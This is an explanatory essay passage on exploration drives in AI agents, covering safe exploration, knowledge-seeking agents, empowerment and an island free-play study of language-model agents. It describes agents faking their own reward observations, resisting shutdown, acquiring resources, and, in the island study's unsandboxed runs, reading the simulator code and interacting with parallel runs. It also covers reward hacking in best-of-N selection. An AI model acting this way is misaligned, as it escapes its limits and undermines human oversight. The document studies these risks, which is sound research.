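A curriculum changes the problems instead of the reward. Cai and colleagues sample up to 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model can barely solve and which it can't solve at all. In each of three rounds, they pick 20 problems near that boundary and train the model on a teacher's worked solutions before continuing with GRPO. The model can then get some answers in a group right. Across five models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is a much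 larger gain in coverage than most bonuses have shown, but part of it comes from the teacher's knowledge, and a model with no stronger teacher still has to find its first right answer by exploring. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

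## Do novelty-seeking drives matter for how future agents behave?

Why an agent explores matters more when its mistakes can't be undone. Robots, and software agents with access to real accounts and servers, can make such mistakes. By contrast, a language model that tries an unusual approach to a maths problem risks only a wrong answer, and an Atari agent that jumps into a pit just starts a new game. An agent may explore because its designers rewarded novelty, as in RND. It may also explore because it needs information for its task, even if exploration itself isn't rewarded. A language model may have picked up habits of curiosity from human-written text.

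### When a mistake is permanent

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This holds in a simulator that restarts, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase and break. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a list of practical problems in AI safety.

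*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without ergodicity. Its theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected return in any computable environment eventually approaches the best return available from their current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this weak requirement, because no policy could do better from there.

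Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause it with some fixed minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

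The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every plan. Suppose it tries a plan n times and then gives it up for good. Its experience can't rule out a world where try n + 1 brings maximum reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too, so it can never give the plan up. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

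The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximum reward forever, a condition called No Heaven. An agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. The theorem also assumes that the environment never restarts and that the agent can't exclude any computable environment in advance. The event could equally be an accident that kills bystanders, if the agent keeps having chances to cause one. But the theorem doesn't predict how soon any of this would happen.

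Practical agents do not meet the condition. Epsilon-greedy is not asymptotically optimal in such a wide class of environments, and neither is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent stops exploring. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. On a scale where maximum reward forever is worth 1, trying the second button once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 is 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stick with the first button. The theorem is therefore best read as a reason not to demand asymptotic optimality in a dangerous world.

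Cohen and colleagues list several ways to explore more safely, each of which may reduce the agent's reward. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst outcome consistent with its data. An agent with limited exploration takes only actions that it can probably reverse, or that probably lead to states similar to ones it has seen. Both may miss something good in unfamiliar states. The second also needs a reliable measure of similarity, a difficulty it shares with count-based bonuses.

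Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee's return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero, because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite and so it has only a finite amount to learn.

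Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells were traps. An agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. However, the guarantee does not cover Mentee's own actions, so it may walk into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen.

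### An agent that only wants to know

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* considers an agent whose only goal is knowledge, with no task reward. The agent starts with a prior over every computable environment. Each observation rules out the environments that would have produced something else, and the agent tries to minimize the total prior probability of those that remain.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared a knowledge-seeking agent with three others: one that seeks reward, one that seeks a fixed goal and one that seeks correct predictions. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show maximum reward forever. If its average reward without the box is r, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box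 exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5. The goal-seeking agent can make the box show the goal as achieved, and the prediction-seeking agent can make it show something predictable.

A box that lets an agent write its own observations is no use to a knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, four of which contain a box. By writing its own observations, the agent can at best learn that it is in one of those four, so the worlds it has not ruled out still have a total probability of 1/4. It has to observe the world outside the box to find out which one it is in and reduce that total to 1/16. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the research institute MIRI, Orseau gives the same reason, that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked".

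This is an informal argument about an ideal agent, and it covers only constant use of the box. When outcomes are random, the noise also distracts the original agent from working out which environment it is in, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). This is the noisy-TV problem again. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by rewarding information gain instead. The resulting agent also avoids inescapable traps, but only those it has some reason to expect.

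An agent can be harmful even if it doesn't tamper with its own observations. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which in effect makes the agent mortal. The knowledge-seeking agent then tries to survive, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. By the same reasoning, it has reason to acquire more instruments, energy and computing power, which would allow more experiments. Ring and Orseau still concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited of the four for artificial general intelligence, but they were comparing how well the agents pursue their intended goals, not how they treat people.

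Elon Musk has made a related argument that curiosity would make AI safer. *Some quotes & few personal opinions*, a forum comment about the founding of Musk's company xAI, cites reports that the company would build a "maximally curious" AI. Musk expected such an AI to favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that valued truth above all would be lethal, because happy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

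Both objections seem right about an agent whose only goal is knowledge and that has enough power to override people. Such an agent has reason to study whatever interests it, but studying something may be compatible with confining or dissecting it. The objections apply much less to a small exploration bonus that fades during training. Information gain also fades as an agent learns, but this offers little reassurance if the agent is studying the whole universe.

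### Is empowerment a drive for power?

An agent rewarded for empowerment, the influence its actions can have on what it later observes, arguably has a reason to seek power in the ordinary sense. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then have no influence. If empowerment is measured over a long enough period, money, tools and allies also increase it, because they let the agent bring about a greater number of different outcomes.

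Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can produce, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. A dial with 1,024 settings gives an agent 10 bits of empowerment, while a switch that turns off a city's electricity gives it 1 bit if the agent observes only whether the lights are on. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent earns an average of half a bit per step just by changing a digit on a display. Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, so an agent can maximise it without ever using its influence on anyone.

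The danger of rewarding empowerment therefore depends on how far ahead it is measured and what the agent observes. An agent with a short horizon and a simple display can maximize its empowerment with a toy, but if the horizon were long and the observations of the world detailed, keeping options open would look much more like seeking power. These are deductions from the formula. Experiments with empowerment and related skill rewards have mostly used small worlds and simulated bodies, where an agent can gain little power.

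### Thirty hours on an island

In October 2026, MIT researchers reported in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) what language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task. The researchers connected 13 agents to bodies on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of it and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared each agent's context, so the agent could carry over only what it had written in its files.

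The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures with the cubes, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments on the island's physics. They started in identical conditions but developed different habits. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, one in the second hour and another only in the last. One agent drew figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, in 25 consecutive sessions and never set foot on a raised platform. Another recorded 50 cycles of juggling, realised that the cube had not been flying between catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

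Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on a fresh copy of the island with a stated goal, and compared it with 13 agents that had empty memory files:

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
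| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but the two lowest towers | Similar scores |

The model's weights did not change, so the gains came from the agents' notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, and an agent can build more only if it knows that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, its typical result fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed about the same. Some agents also found that a block flies much higher if they throw it while jumping. The researchers hadn't known this was possible, because a coding model had added the effect when it wrote the simulator.

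Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief significantly raised its score for the tallest tower. The agent that drew pictures had marked the claim that jumping was useless for climbing as "verified" and told itself not to waste time on it, so it had no reason to test the claim again.

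The comparison shows that experience of the island helped, but not that free play is better practice than set tasks, because no group spent 30 hours on set tasks.

It is also unclear how spontaneous the play was. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic prompt to continue doing whatever it wanted. Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

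The researchers ran five more agents without the personality file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The file was therefore not necessary for this variety. It was not sufficient either, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 agents received it and did far fewer kinds of things. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. These models ran in different coding assistants, with five agents each, so the model may not be the only cause. The shorter prompt also kept the memory templates, which called for techniques and hypotheses, and the study describes no run without the messages to continue. The results support the conclusion that Opus 4.7 finds varied things to do when it is prompted to keep going.

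In early runs without a sandbox, some agents explored beyond the island, reading the simulator's source code or coming across parallel runs and beginning to interact with them. Some inferred from the folders around them that they were subjects in an experiment. The researchers then cut off access to everything except the island and the agent's own workspace.

### Novelty as a warning

An agent can also use a novelty signal to avoid the unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) applies this idea to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model, a network trained to judge quality, picks the one it scores highest. A larger N raises the chance that at least one answer is good, but also the chance that the reward model overrates a bad one. Picking such an answer is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure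 without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

Their method, caution, reverses the sign of an RND-style bonus:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ ‖P − T‖²

T is a list of the reward model's internal features for an answer. P is the output of a predictor trained to reproduce those features on typical answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large difference between P and T suggests that the answer is unlike those the reward model scores reliably. The predictor trains only once, before any selection, so the penalty doesn't fade.

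Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the answers and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

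On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model's choices were almost always wrong at N = 512. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best on both BigBench-Hard and MATH-500, so part of the benefit came from relying less on an inaccurate reward model. With the best weight on GSM8K, using the reward model's features as the target gave 81.0% at N = 512, while using a random network, as in ordinary RND, gave 74.9%.

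Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N). Their experiments only select among finished answers, so they don't show whether the penalty would limit reward hacking during training, when a model could learn to produce bad answers that look familiar.

Whether to reward or penalise novelty depends on whether mistakes get corrected. R-MAX can treat unknown actions as excellent because it will try them and correct its estimates. Best-of-N selection has no such correction, so an overrated answer goes straight to the user. However, penalising novelty also penalises correct solutions that nobody has thought of before.

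### Which drives do today's systems have?

Novelty rewards are common in research on games and simulated robots. Published language-model examples such as *CDE* and ExpDis use models with a few billion parameters. The largest developers rarely disclose their training rewards in full, so outsiders can't rule out that they use something similar. Novelty rewards are given during training, so a model that doesn't learn after release no longer receives them, but it can keep the habits they reinforced.

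Current agents already explore in order to complete tasks. GPT-6 Astra has to discover the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game before it can win, and a coding agent searches unfamiliar files to find a bug. This kind of exploration normally stops when more information would no longer help. It doesn't require a novelty-seeking drive, so removing a novelty bonus would not prevent it. The relevant safeguards are limits on what the agent can access and what it can do without approval.

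The island agents are the best evidence for curious habits without a novelty reward, since they received no reward during the run. Plausible sources of these habits include human writing about play and discovery and later training that shapes a model's character, but Cloos and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. They propose strengthening the tendency to play, possibly with intrinsic-motivation methods, which could turn a habit into a trained drive. They also warn that optimising for play alone could weaken instruction-following and human oversight, and recommend that agents play only in sandboxed worlds with full recording.
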